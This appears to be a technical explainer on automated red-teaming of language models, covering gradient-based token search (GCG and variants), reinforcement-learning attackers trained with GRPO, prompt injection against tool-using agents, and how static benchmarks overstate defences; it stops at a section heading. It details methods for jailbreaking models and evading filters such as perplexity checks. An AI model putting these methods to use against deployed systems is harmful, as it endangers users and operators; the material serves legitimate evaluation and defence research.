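# Combining reinforcement-learning attackers with gradient-based search in language-model red-teaming

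## What an adaptive attacker is and why evaluators build one

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. Developers do it before they release a model, and outside evaluators do it to check developers' claims. Attacking by hand is slow, so researchers have written programs to do it. Two kinds are prominent. One is a separate language model that learns to write attacks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The other is a search that edits the attacking text piece by piece, guided by the target model's gradients, which estimate how a change to the input would change the output. The two methods have nearly opposite strengths, so combining them is a natural thing to try. Judging whether the combined attack is better than either method alone takes some care, and the first step is to establish what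 the attacker is up against and what counts as success.

### The target and the judge

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. An attacker can therefore use the probability of a compliant reply to measure how likely the model is to go along with a request, and use an optimiser to increase it.

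Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add further protection, such as a filter on inputs or outputs. An attack targets both the model and any defences around it.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants content that the model was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will read while it works, such as an email or a hotel review, and the model follows the planted instruction instead of the instructions of the user, who is usually the victim. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) traces this weakness to how the input reaches the model. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the email all arrive as one long token sequence, with only special marker tokens between them, and nothing in the architecture separates instructions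 from data. This becomes serious with agents, which are models that can operate tools, because a successful injection can make them send an email or move money.

The judge decides whether an attack worked. It can be a list of keywords, a trained classifier, another language model, or a program that inspects what the agent did. Early judges were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, treated any reply as a successful attack if it contained none of 29 stock phrases, most of them apologies and refusals, so gibberish would have counted as a success.

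Two test sets appear often in this literature. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), built for jailbreaks, lists 510 harmful behaviours that an attack should try to draw out of a model. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts an agent to work in simulated settings such as an office or a bank, with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved their goal.

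The headline result on either is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a harmful behaviour $y$, a target $f$ and $N$ attack inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The number means little unless you also know how many tries the attacker had. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained an attacker against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and sampled ten injections for each test case. Of the individual injections, 18.3% worked. Of the test cases, 45.0% fell to at least one of the ten. Both figures describe the same attacker and the same target.

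### What the attacker can see

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access:

- **White-box:** the attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients.
- **Black-box with output scores:** the attacker can send any input and gets back the model's scores for the possible next tokens, but sees nothing inside.
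- **Black-box with text only:** the attacker can send any input and sees only the finished reply.

A developer has white-box access to its own model, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight one. An outsider testing a commercial chatbot can often only send prompts and read the replies.

The levels of access are nested. Anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and anyone with the scores can generate the text, so a white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one, but in practice it sometimes does. Hofer and colleagues attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a white-box search introduced by Zou and colleagues) and with TAP, a black-box method in which one language model keeps rewriting the attack and another grades it. TAP scored 45.2% and GCG 24.1%, a gap they attribute to unstable optimisation under reasonable compute budgets.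 GCG missed many working attacks, so its score alone would have made the model look much safer than it was.

Evaluators have to make assumptions about the attacker's resources as well as its access to the model. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker a large amount of computing power, reasoning that a defence is not fundamentally secure if a day's work on a GPU cluster can break it. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) use a more limited attacker that does not know which defence is running, sees only whether an injection succeeded, and gets six rounds of rewriting. The first set-up tests the worst case, while the second is closer to what a stranger with an API account could do. Both are useful, as long as results from one are not compared with results from the other.

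### Fixed tests and adapted attacks

The easiest way to test a defence is with a static attack, which means collecting attack inputs that worked on some earlier model, running them all, and reporting the success rate. This is fast and anyone can repeat it, but the result can be close to meaningless.

Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard injection template against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, and it succeeded 0% of the time. When they let a language model rewrite the injections over up to 800 queries, using the target's responses as feedback, the success rate rose to 75%. The 0% showed only that one template did not work on one model, and a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect score on the same test. Ma and colleagues had the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time on the undefended model, so every defence they added started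 from a near-zero rate.

A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by recognising the specific attacks used in the test. PIGuard is a classifier that screens incoming text for injections, and on GPT-4o-mini it cut the static attack's success rate to 0.0%. Ma and colleagues then rewrote the attack over six rounds, and the rate rose to 28.0%. The filter had learned to recognise the canonical injections, which is much easier than learning to recognise injections in general.

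An adaptive attack is one that has been changed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Running a well-known optimiser on its default settings does not qualify, although Nasr and colleagues complain that many defence papers test nothing stronger. When they tuned and scaled up their own attacks, they broke most of the twelve published defences they tested. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this problem with AgentDojo. They wrote in 2024 that it was "not meant to be a static benchmark" and designed it so that others could add new attacks, but many people still used it as a fixed set of tests.

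Researchers had already learned this lesson on image classifiers, where an attacker makes the classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke ten methods for detecting such pictures by choosing a suitable objective for each. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven of them disrupted the gradients that attackers rely on but left the classifier's errors in place, and workarounds broke six of these completely and one partially. Defenders then started testing adaptively, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen of the newer defences they chose, nearly all of which had been tested this way. A common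 mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack adapted to a different defence. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks generated during training, still holds up in practice according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it scales poorly and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

As Athalye and colleagues point out, one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. No experiment can show that, but a failed attack can make robustness more likely, depending on how good the attack was. A weak attack fails against strong and weak defences alike, so its failure tells you almost nothing. A strong attack's failure is better evidence, especially if there is a reason for it. For example, Progent restricts which tools an agent may use according to what the user asked for, so clever phrasing is not much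 help when the tool is off limits. Ma and colleagues had a success rate of only 7.7% against it on GPT-4o-mini, though they used only six rounds, so the true figure could be higher.

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This is hard to reconcile with automated red-teaming, because evaluators who train an attacker are more or less betting that adaptive attacks can be at least partly automated.

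### One loop, two attackers

Nasr and colleagues fit all of these attacks, including the ones people write by hand, into one loop with four steps. Propose some candidate inputs. Score them against the target. Select the promising ones. Update whatever produces the next batch, then go round again. Token search and a trained attacker fill in the steps like this:

| Step | Token search (GCG) | Trained attacker |
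|---|---|---|
| Propose | Swaps of a single token in the current input | Whole passages of text |
| Score | The exact probability of a chosen reply | Any number that ranks attempts, even bare success or failure |
| Select | The one swap that scores best | Attempts that beat others from the same group |
| Update | The input | The attacker's weights |

In GCG, the chosen reply is normally a compliant opening phrase, called an affirmative target. The gradient gives only a rough estimate of how much each possible swap would raise that phrase's probability, so the search runs a few hundred of the most promising swaps through the model to get the exact figure for each. According to Nasr and colleagues, optimising a 20-token string usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total.

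Their trained attacker, by contrast, reads a description of the defence, writes an attack, sees the target's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The session's score is the best of the five. After 32 sessions on the same test case, the GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make the higher-scoring sessions more likely. The attacker therefore adapts both within a session and through changes to its weights, but only the weight changes persist after the session ends.

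A trained attacker can work with text alone, but not all do. For several defences, Nasr and colleagues based the reward partly or wholly on the probability the target model assigned to a particular harmful string. Computing this reward requires output scores, the middle level of access.

### Why combine them

Token search benefits from the large amount of information in a gradient. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, one backward pass estimates the effect of each of the 640,000 possible token swaps. A trained attacker that learns only whether it succeeded gets a single bit per attempt. But the gradient estimates are local, covering only single swaps from the current text, so they cannot reveal an entirely different approach.

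The search also needs the weights. An attacker without them can optimise against an open model and hope that the result transfers to the target. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with strings they optimised on smaller open models. In 2026, however, Hofer and colleagues found that injections from small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

Successful GCG attacks tend to surround the request with scraps of code and unrelated words. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) notes that defenders commonly block such text with perplexity filters, which flag input to which a language model assigns very low probability.

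A trained attacker starts from a model that already writes fluent prose, so this kind of filter is much less of an obstacle. It can also apply what it learns to new cases. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained an attacker on 100 examples from a single dataset and then used it on 13 benchmarks, whereas a search that optimises case by case has to run again for each new case. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* trained against GPT-5.6-Terra and then succeeded on 47.3% of test cases within ten tries against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never trained against. Token search can also produce a reusable attack by optimising one string over many requests at once, but the result is still a single fixed string.

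The trouble with the trained attacker is getting it started. GRPO learns by comparing attempts within a group, so a group in which every attempt fails teaches it nothing, and neither does one in which every attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, then a group of $K$ independent attempts contains something to learn from with probability

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

For groups of ten, a success rate of one in ten makes about 65% of groups useful, and a rate of one in a thousand makes about 1% useful. At zero there is no signal. This happened when Yin and colleagues used two existing methods to train attackers directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and both methods ended at 0%. They reached 45.0% against Terra only after training the attacker on easier targets.

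Each method might therefore supply something the other lacks. A gradient search could find the first few successes for an attacker that has none to learn from, and an attacker could provide a fluent starting point for the search in place of random tokens. However, any pipeline that uses the target's own gradients needs the target's weights, so unlike the trained attacker alone, it can't be used on closed models. Running the search on an open-weight substitute avoids this problem, but the combination then depends on the kind of transfer that failed against GPT-5.

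## Setting up gradient-based token search

To attack a model with GCG, an evaluator takes a request that the model refuses and adds a block of editable tokens, typically 20 at the end. The search leaves the request unchanged and replaces the added tokens one at a time to make the model more likely to begin its reply with the affirmative target.

### One step of the search

Write $x$ for the whole input, including the editable tokens, and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ for the tokens of the affirmative target. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target:

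$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(t_h \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{h-1}).$$

A lower loss is better for the attacker. At a loss of 0, the model is certain to open with the target phrase. At 0.69 it does so half the time, and at 6.9 about one time in a thousand.

Testing every possible swap would take hundreds of thousands of forward passes, or runs of the input through the model, so GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist. This takes a small trick, because tokens are discrete and you can't normally differentiate with respect to a choice of word. The trick is to represent each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying that vector by a table of weights gives the token's embedding, a list of ordinary numbers that the rest of the model computes with. The loss therefore has a derivative with respect to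 every entry of the one-hot vector, even though only the all-or-nothing vectors correspond to real text. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, write the estimated effect of replacing token $x_i$ with token $v$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i \to v}) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx (E_v - E_{x_i})^\top \nabla_{u_i}\mathcal{L}(x),$$

where $E_v$ is the embedding of $v$ and $\nabla_{u_i}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$.

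With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, one step goes like this:

1. Run the current input forward and backward once to get the gradient.
2. For each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimated effect.
3. Make 512 candidates. Each is a copy of the current string with one token changed, at a random position, to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run all 512 through the model and compute the exact loss of each.
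5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from it.

The shortlists together hold 5,120 swaps, and each step tests at most a tenth of them. The last instruction replaces the current string with the winner without comparing the two, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

The forward passes are necessary because the gradient gives only a linear estimate of how a swap changes the loss. The estimate is accurate for tiny movements in embedding space, but a swap jumps from one token to another, so a swap with an excellent estimate can easily make the loss worse. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, call the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation of the resulting loss". The gradient only has to put some good swaps on the shortlist, and forward passes then determine which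 one to use.

Small details of this procedure have a surprisingly large effect. An older method, AutoPrompt, is nearly identical to GCG but chooses one position before generating candidates, instead of spreading them over all 20. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make a model output an exact harmful string, using the same number of forward passes for both. With the open model Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. Two other methods, which optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens and then convert them to real ones, scored zero on both models.

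Sampling positions uniformly is probably not the best choice either. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, traced 1,000 steps of GCG and found that the winning swap usually replaced a token whose own gradient entry was positive, meaning the token was pushing the loss up. They restricted the search to those positions and let it change several tokens at once. The attack ran up to 1.5 times as fast, and its success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 54% to 74%, but it is hard to say which change helped more because they were made together.

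To find one string that works on many requests, the search sums the losses and gradients over all of them. Zou and colleagues got better results when they started with one request and added the next only after the string worked on the earlier ones. The search can also sum over several models if they share a tokenizer. Otherwise, the gradient entries refer to different tokens.

### What a run costs

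Zhao and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a single A100 GPU and found that each step took 9.2 seconds and about 202 trillion arithmetic operations. A standard run of 500 steps evaluates 256,000 candidates, so producing one string takes 77 minutes and about $10^{17}$ operations, and a test set of 100 requests takes more than five days. At 7 billion parameters, the model is small by current standards.

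The 512 forward passes take up nearly all of that time, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a way to run fewer of them. Their method, probe sampling, first scores every candidate with a much smaller model, GPT-2. It also scores a few of them with the real target and checks how well the two rankings agree. If they agree well, it uses GPT-2's scores to discard most of the remaining candidates. This cut the time per step to 2.6 seconds, and the success rate rose from 69% to 81%. They guess that the added randomness helps a greedy search escape dead ends, which might explain why the approximation didn't make the attack slightly worse, as would normally be expected.

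Because the full run takes so much compute, people shorten it but still call it GCG. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it with 10 steps of 128 candidates each. That makes 1,280 evaluations, one two-hundredth of the standard run. Withstanding such a short attack is very weak evidence that a defence works, so the step and candidate counts need to appear next to any GCG result.

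### Choosing the target phrase

The search optimises for an opening phrase, although the attacker wants the harmful content that follows it. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target but rejected it for two reasons. A request has many acceptable answers, and the one the attacker wrote down may be unlikely for the model being attacked. A full answer also fits only one request, so it cannot be the target for a string meant to work on many requests.

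A very short target fails in a different way. If the target is just the word "sure", the search can lower the loss by changing the subject, for example with tokens that lead the model to agree to tell a joke instead of answering the request. Zou and colleagues therefore used a target phrase that expresses agreement and repeats the request.

An affirmative target still relies on the model continuing as it began. The loss covers only the opening phrase, so a reply that agrees and then refuses or produces something useless scores as well as a harmful one. This failure is easy to recognise because many outputs contain the target phrase but the judge still marks them as failures. One remedy is to replace the affirmative target with a reward for the whole reply, using methods from reinforcement learning.

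When attacking an agent, the attacker wants an action rather than a text. The search can target the exact tool call, written in the agent's JSON format, or a plain sentence in which the agent says it will do the task. Hofer and colleagues compared the two and found that the sentence led to success in about 13% of attempts and the tool call in about 5%. The tool call probably did worse because JSON takes many tokens and one wrong bracket ruins it. An easier target helps the search make progress, but it is less closely connected to what the attacker wants.

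### Where the editable tokens go

Most work on GCG puts the editable tokens after the request, largely out of habit. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) also tested them before the request, using 100 harmful requests and five open models. Neither position was consistently better. On Qwen2.5-7B, strings before the request succeeded 60% of the time and strings after it 45%, while on Mistral-7B the rates were 71% and 94%.

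They also moved finished strings to the other end of the prompt and counted an attack as successful if it worked in either position. On Vicuna-7B, this raised the success rate for strings optimised in front of the request from 83% to 99%, though some of that increase might come simply from having two tries. In one transfer test, strings optimised after the request on Llama-2 worked on 24% of requests when sent to Vicuna in the same position, and on 73% when either position counted. Position must have mattered here, because two tries that each work on 24% of requests can succeed on at most 48%.

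For prompt injection, the usual placement of the optimized tokens, after the planted instruction, may be a particularly bad one. Hofer and colleagues tested different placements of 30 tokens in AgentDojo's office tasks. The success rate was about 3% with all the tokens after the instruction, 8% with all of them before it, and 14% with them split between the two sides. An evaluator who tried only the usual placement would have concluded that the model was several times more robust than it is.

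### From tokens back to text

The search edits a list of token IDs, but a real attacker can only send text, which the target's tokenizer may split into different tokens. For example, the search might place the tokens "not" and "able" next to each other. Together they spell "notable", which the tokenizer may well treat as a single token. The model then receives an input that the search never scored, so the optimised loss no longer applies.

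Hofer and colleagues guard against this by converting every candidate to text and back, and rejecting it if the tokens change. They also allow only printable ASCII characters, so that the string stays intact when stored in the data formats that agents read. Both rules shrink the search space, which presumably reduces performance somewhat. An evaluator who skips them should at least recompute the final loss from the text. If it is much higher than the loss recorded during the search, re-tokenisation is the likely cause.

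The loss doesn't reward readable text, which is why perplexity filters catch GCG strings. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) replaces the gradient with a diffusion language model, which uses the words on both sides of a gap to suggest tokens that would fit. The search still uses the target model's loss to choose which candidate to keep. Limiting the search to text that the diffusion model rates as plausible excludes many strings that might have worked, but a filter is less likely to catch those that remain. The method also no longer needs the target model's gradients, only the probability that the model assigns to the target phrase.

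### When the loss falls and the attack still fails

Besides a poorly chosen target phrase, overfitting can also cause an attack to fail despite a low loss. The search finds a string that suits one request or one model extremely well but is useless on others.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents design and tune token searches. One of its experiments tried to make GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, pass harmful messages as safe. The experiment optimised every method on one harmful query and tested it on 40 others. TAO, I-GCG and MAC are published descendants of GCG.

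| Search method | Loss on the training query | Loss on the other queries | Success on the other queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent-designed, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Agent-designed, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |

TAO has the best training loss of the five methods but the worst success rate. Loss on the other queries ranks all five correctly by success rate. The target phrase was the classifier's "safe" verdict, which is exactly what the attacker wanted, so the choice of target does not explain the mismatch between training loss and success rate.

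The same thing happens between models. Zou and colleagues optimised one string on four open models and, during the run, tested it on commercial models the search could not access. In the first half, the loss fell and the success rate on the commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss kept falling slowly, but the success rate fell too. A string meant for other requests or other models should therefore be chosen by how well it works on a held-out set, which may mean stopping well before step 500.

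### GCG against TAP on AgentDojo

In the comparison where TAP outperformed GCG, Hofer and colleagues used 80 task pairs, made by combining five user tasks with four injection tasks in each of AgentDojo's four settings. The targets were Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and GPT-5. GCG evaluated 256 candidates at each of 800 steps, or 204,800 in total. In TAP, GPT-5 wrote and revised the injections through up to five levels of a search tree, and GPT-5-mini graded each attempt from 1 to 10. The researchers repeated every optimisation four times and tested each resulting injection six times.

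The 45.2% for TAP and 24.1% for GCG on Qwen3-4B come from the version of each attack that produces one reusable wrapper for any planted instruction. Using a separate attack for each task pair gave almost the same results, 44.6% and 23.0%. The two methods can be compared directly only on Qwen3-4B, a small model, because TAP could not run on Gemma3-4B for technical reasons and GCG could not run on GPT-5 without its weights.

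Some of their data fits their explanation that GCG's optimisation is unstable. In two of the four settings, about 50% of task pairs were successfully attacked in at least one of the four GCG runs, but the average success rate was only about 25%, so success depended a lot on the run.

The design does not isolate instability as the cause, though, because the two attacks differ in several other ways:

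- **The attacker model.** When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the writer, the reusable version of TAP dropped from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG. The task-specific version still won, with 36.6%. Part of the headline gap is therefore down to how well GPT-5 writes injections.
- **The space to work in.** GCG had 30 tokens around a fixed instruction, while TAP could write several sentences.
- **The objective.** GCG was trying to make the agent say that it would do the task, and TAP got a grade for what the agent said and did. A perfect optimiser would still lose some attacks to that difference.

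A fairly simple check of the failed GCG strings' loss would separate these explanations. If the loss is still high, the optimisation is the problem, and a longer run or more restarts should help. If the loss is low and the agent outputs a promise to act but never acts, the target phrase is the problem, and extra compute would not help. Until someone runs this check, instability is only a plausible explanation. The ranking also isn't universal, since the reusable GCG attack matched or beat TAP on the office tasks.

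The transfer result is firmer. They selected 20 task pairs on which GCG strings had worked against Qwen3-4B and sent those strings to seven other models. The strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time against larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reusable strings succeeded 7.7% of the time. Two things weaken the conclusion. GPT-5 is a hard target, and even TAP, which attacked it directly, succeeded only 4.7% of the time. Also, all the strings were optimised on a single model, whereas the strings that transferred successfully in 2023 were optimised on several at once. Whether joint optimisation would still help against current models is an open question.

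### How much the gradient contributes

The most troublesome result for GCG also comes from Hofer and colleagues, who replaced the gradient shortlists with random tokens and changed nothing else, including the forward passes that choose the winning candidate. Across the two settings they tried, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The difference may be noise, but there is no sign that the gradient helped. GCG's success in these tests seems to have come entirely from testing hundreds of candidates and keeping the best.

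Ciosek and colleagues also ran GCG without computing gradients, in their case by predicting them. They recorded a model's internal activations and true gradients during ordinary GCG runs on 80 requests, then fitted a linear map from the activations to the gradients. During the attack, the map's output replaces the backward pass. Success rates on HarmBench were similar with predicted and real gradients: 50.9% and 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4% and 17.2% on Llama-2-7B, and 4.4% and 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. Wherever any attacks succeeded, the version with predicted gradients produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second.

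Removing the backward pass should save almost no time when a step also includes 512 forward passes, so that speed-up probably depends on testing far fewer candidates. Their attack on Llama-2-7B ran 25 steps in roughly ten seconds, or 0.4 seconds per step, while Zhao and colleagues needed 9.2 seconds per step on the same type of GPU. At the standard setting of 512 candidates, most of the gain might disappear.

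It is also unclear what the predictor has learned. The study compares it with random strings, which do much worse, but those strings involved no search. The study doesn't include the comparison that Hofer and colleagues made, with random proposals and real forward passes. If random proposals worked equally well, the predictor would be unnecessary.

These results don't rule out gradient-based token search, because Nasr and colleagues ran only the original GCG, on one of their twelve defences, and better versions now exist. *Claudini* compares 33 published methods under equal compute and finds that tuning their settings makes a large difference. In one test, where the search had to force a model to output random tokens, tuning cut the loss of the strongest published method from 3.78 to 1.70. The best agent-designed search reached 0.12. It mostly recombined published ideas, starting from a gradient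 method that optimises blends of tokens and gradually narrows them down to single ones.

These searches also did well on prompt injection. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, the best tuned method from the literature succeeded 82% of the time and the best agent-designed ones 100%. That task was much easier than AgentDojo because the model only had to output one fixed word, so producing the target phrase achieved the whole goal. It is still unknown how these newer searches would compare with TAP when the agent has to make a correct tool call, and the 24.1% for plain GCG is a poor guide.

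## Training an attacker with reinforcement learning

A trained attacker starts as an ordinary language model prompted to write attacks. Training then repeats a short loop. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting an agent to forward a private email, and samples an input meant to achieve it. The target model responds, and the judge turns the response into a reward, often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. A policy-gradient step then updates the attacker's weights to make high-reward inputs more likely.

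Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this loop in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They trained attackers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on goals taken from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner for language models. A larger model wrote a rubric for each goal, and the judge applied it during training. The trained attackers still beat the untrained Qwen3-8B on goals left out of training, where garak's own detectors replaced the rubrics. They had therefore learned more than how to satisfy one judge.

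### How a policy gradient works

Write $\pi_\phi(x \mid g)$ for the probability that an attacker with weights $\phi$ writes the input $x$ when given the goal $g$, and $r(x)$ for the reward. Training tries to raise the average reward, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x \mid g)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x \mid g)$ is the direction to move the attacker's weights to make $x$ more likely. The trainer samples inputs, computes this direction for each, and moves the weights along it in proportion to the reward. The right-hand side contains no derivative of the reward, so the target and the judge can both be black boxes. The trainer backpropagates only through the attacker, whereas GCG backpropagates through the target model to the input text.

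Trainers normally subtract a baseline from each reward before computing the gradient. Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy, because each attempt is then weighted by its advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than expected.

### From 2022 to GRPO

Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced this set-up in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They used the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model, and a classifier to score how offensive the replies were. Before reinforcement learning, 3.7% of half a million questions drew offensive replies. Afterwards the rate was over 40%, but most of the questions had converged on a single theme.

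Before starting reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the raw model on the questions that had already worked. A small replication, *No Offense Taken* (2023), shows how much this starting point can matter. One attacker's questions drew offensive replies 3.71% of the time before reinforcement learning and only 4.15% after it. Another attacker, fine-tuned on better examples, went from 42.05% to 68.91%.

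Both projects used algorithms that train a second network, called a value model, to predict the reward, and use its prediction as the baseline. In PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which the replication used, the value model is typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO to eliminate the value model. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

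This saves a lot of memory, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than the older methods. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. In red-teaming, every sample requires at least one call to the target, so groups tend to be smaller. The attackers described below use 8 or 15 attempts.

### One group, worked through

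Suppose the attacker makes eight attempts at the same goal and two succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO computes the advantage of attempt $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

so each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The update makes the two successful texts more likely and the six failed ones less likely. Every token in a text gets the same advantage, because the judge scored the attack as a whole and nobody knows which words did the work.

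A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, and the seven failures get −0.38 each. The advantages always add up to zero, so the upward and downward pushes balance.

Two further terms keep the update small. The first clips the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one. With a typical setting of 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt by more than 20% in one round does not increase the objective any further. The second penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the attacker's output distribution has moved from that of the original model.

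When all eight attempts in a group fail, the attacker learns nothing, because every reward equals the mean and so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, so implementations either add a tiny constant to it or set the advantage to zero.

### The sparse-reward problem

Against a well-defended target, most groups contain no successful attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight has no successes with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%. A group of 32 has none about 72% of the time.

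Larger groups therefore help less than they seem to. One group of 32 uses as many target calls as four groups of eight, and both arrangements have the same 28% chance of producing at least one success across the 32 attempts.

People who train models on mathematics can avoid the problem by choosing questions of medium difficulty. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards every group whose rewards are all the same and samples new ones. Yin and colleagues, who developed the attacker PISmith, explain that this fails in red-teaming because the defence sets the difficulty. If the defence blocks nearly everything, the filter discards nearly the whole batch.

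### Training on an easier target as well

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) presents RL-Hammer, a method in which the attacker gets its early successes against a second, weaker target. The attacker is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 310 cases from the prompt-injection benchmark InjecAgent. In this benchmark, the agent has only two tools, the user's and the one the attacker wants it to use.

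Plain GRPO reached about 60% attack success against an undefended copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but stayed near zero against defended models. Training first on the easier, undefended model didn't help either. An attacker with a 100% success rate against Llama had a 0% success rate against GPT-4o. But Wen and colleagues noticed that partway through training on the easy model, the attacker occasionally found attacks that also worked on the robust one, though by the end of training it had specialised and lost this ability.

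They solved this by sending every attempt to both models from the start and setting the reward to the fraction of models it beat. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, three fail on both models, four beat only the easy one, and one beats both. The rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the advantages are −1.13, +0.38 and +1.89. The attacker still learns from beating only the easy model, but the attempt that also beat the robust model gets five times the advantage.

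With this change, the success rate on GPT-4o rose to 98%. GPT-5 required an additional training target. An attacker trained on Llama and GPT-5-mini succeeded against GPT-5-mini 92% of the time but never against GPT-5, while one trained on all three models reached 72% on GPT-5. Wen and colleagues write that their attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against every target, but their own results show 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

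They also removed the KL penalty, since an attacker doesn't need to stay close to a general-purpose assistant. Even a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, noticeably lowered the attacker's rewards. The attacks stayed readable without the penalty, and a perplexity filter caught none of them, compared with 85% of the GCG strings in the same test.

The InjecAgent figures overstate how easily a real agent would be hijacked. On AgentDojo, where the agent has all of its tools available, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those rates are still high, given that the agents carried out the same instructions only 63% and 40% of the time when the researchers presented them openly as user requests.

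The recipe has become a standard test. *Heads of Security* (2026) used it a year later to evaluate a new defence, with the same attacker model, 310 training cases, eight attempts per goal and no KL penalty. Each attacker made 99,200 attempts in training (1,240 steps of 80 attempts), and training against two targets takes even more calls. Wen and colleagues list the number of queries as a limitation and add that a commercial provider might notice them and ban the account.

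### Exploring for longer and learning more from each success

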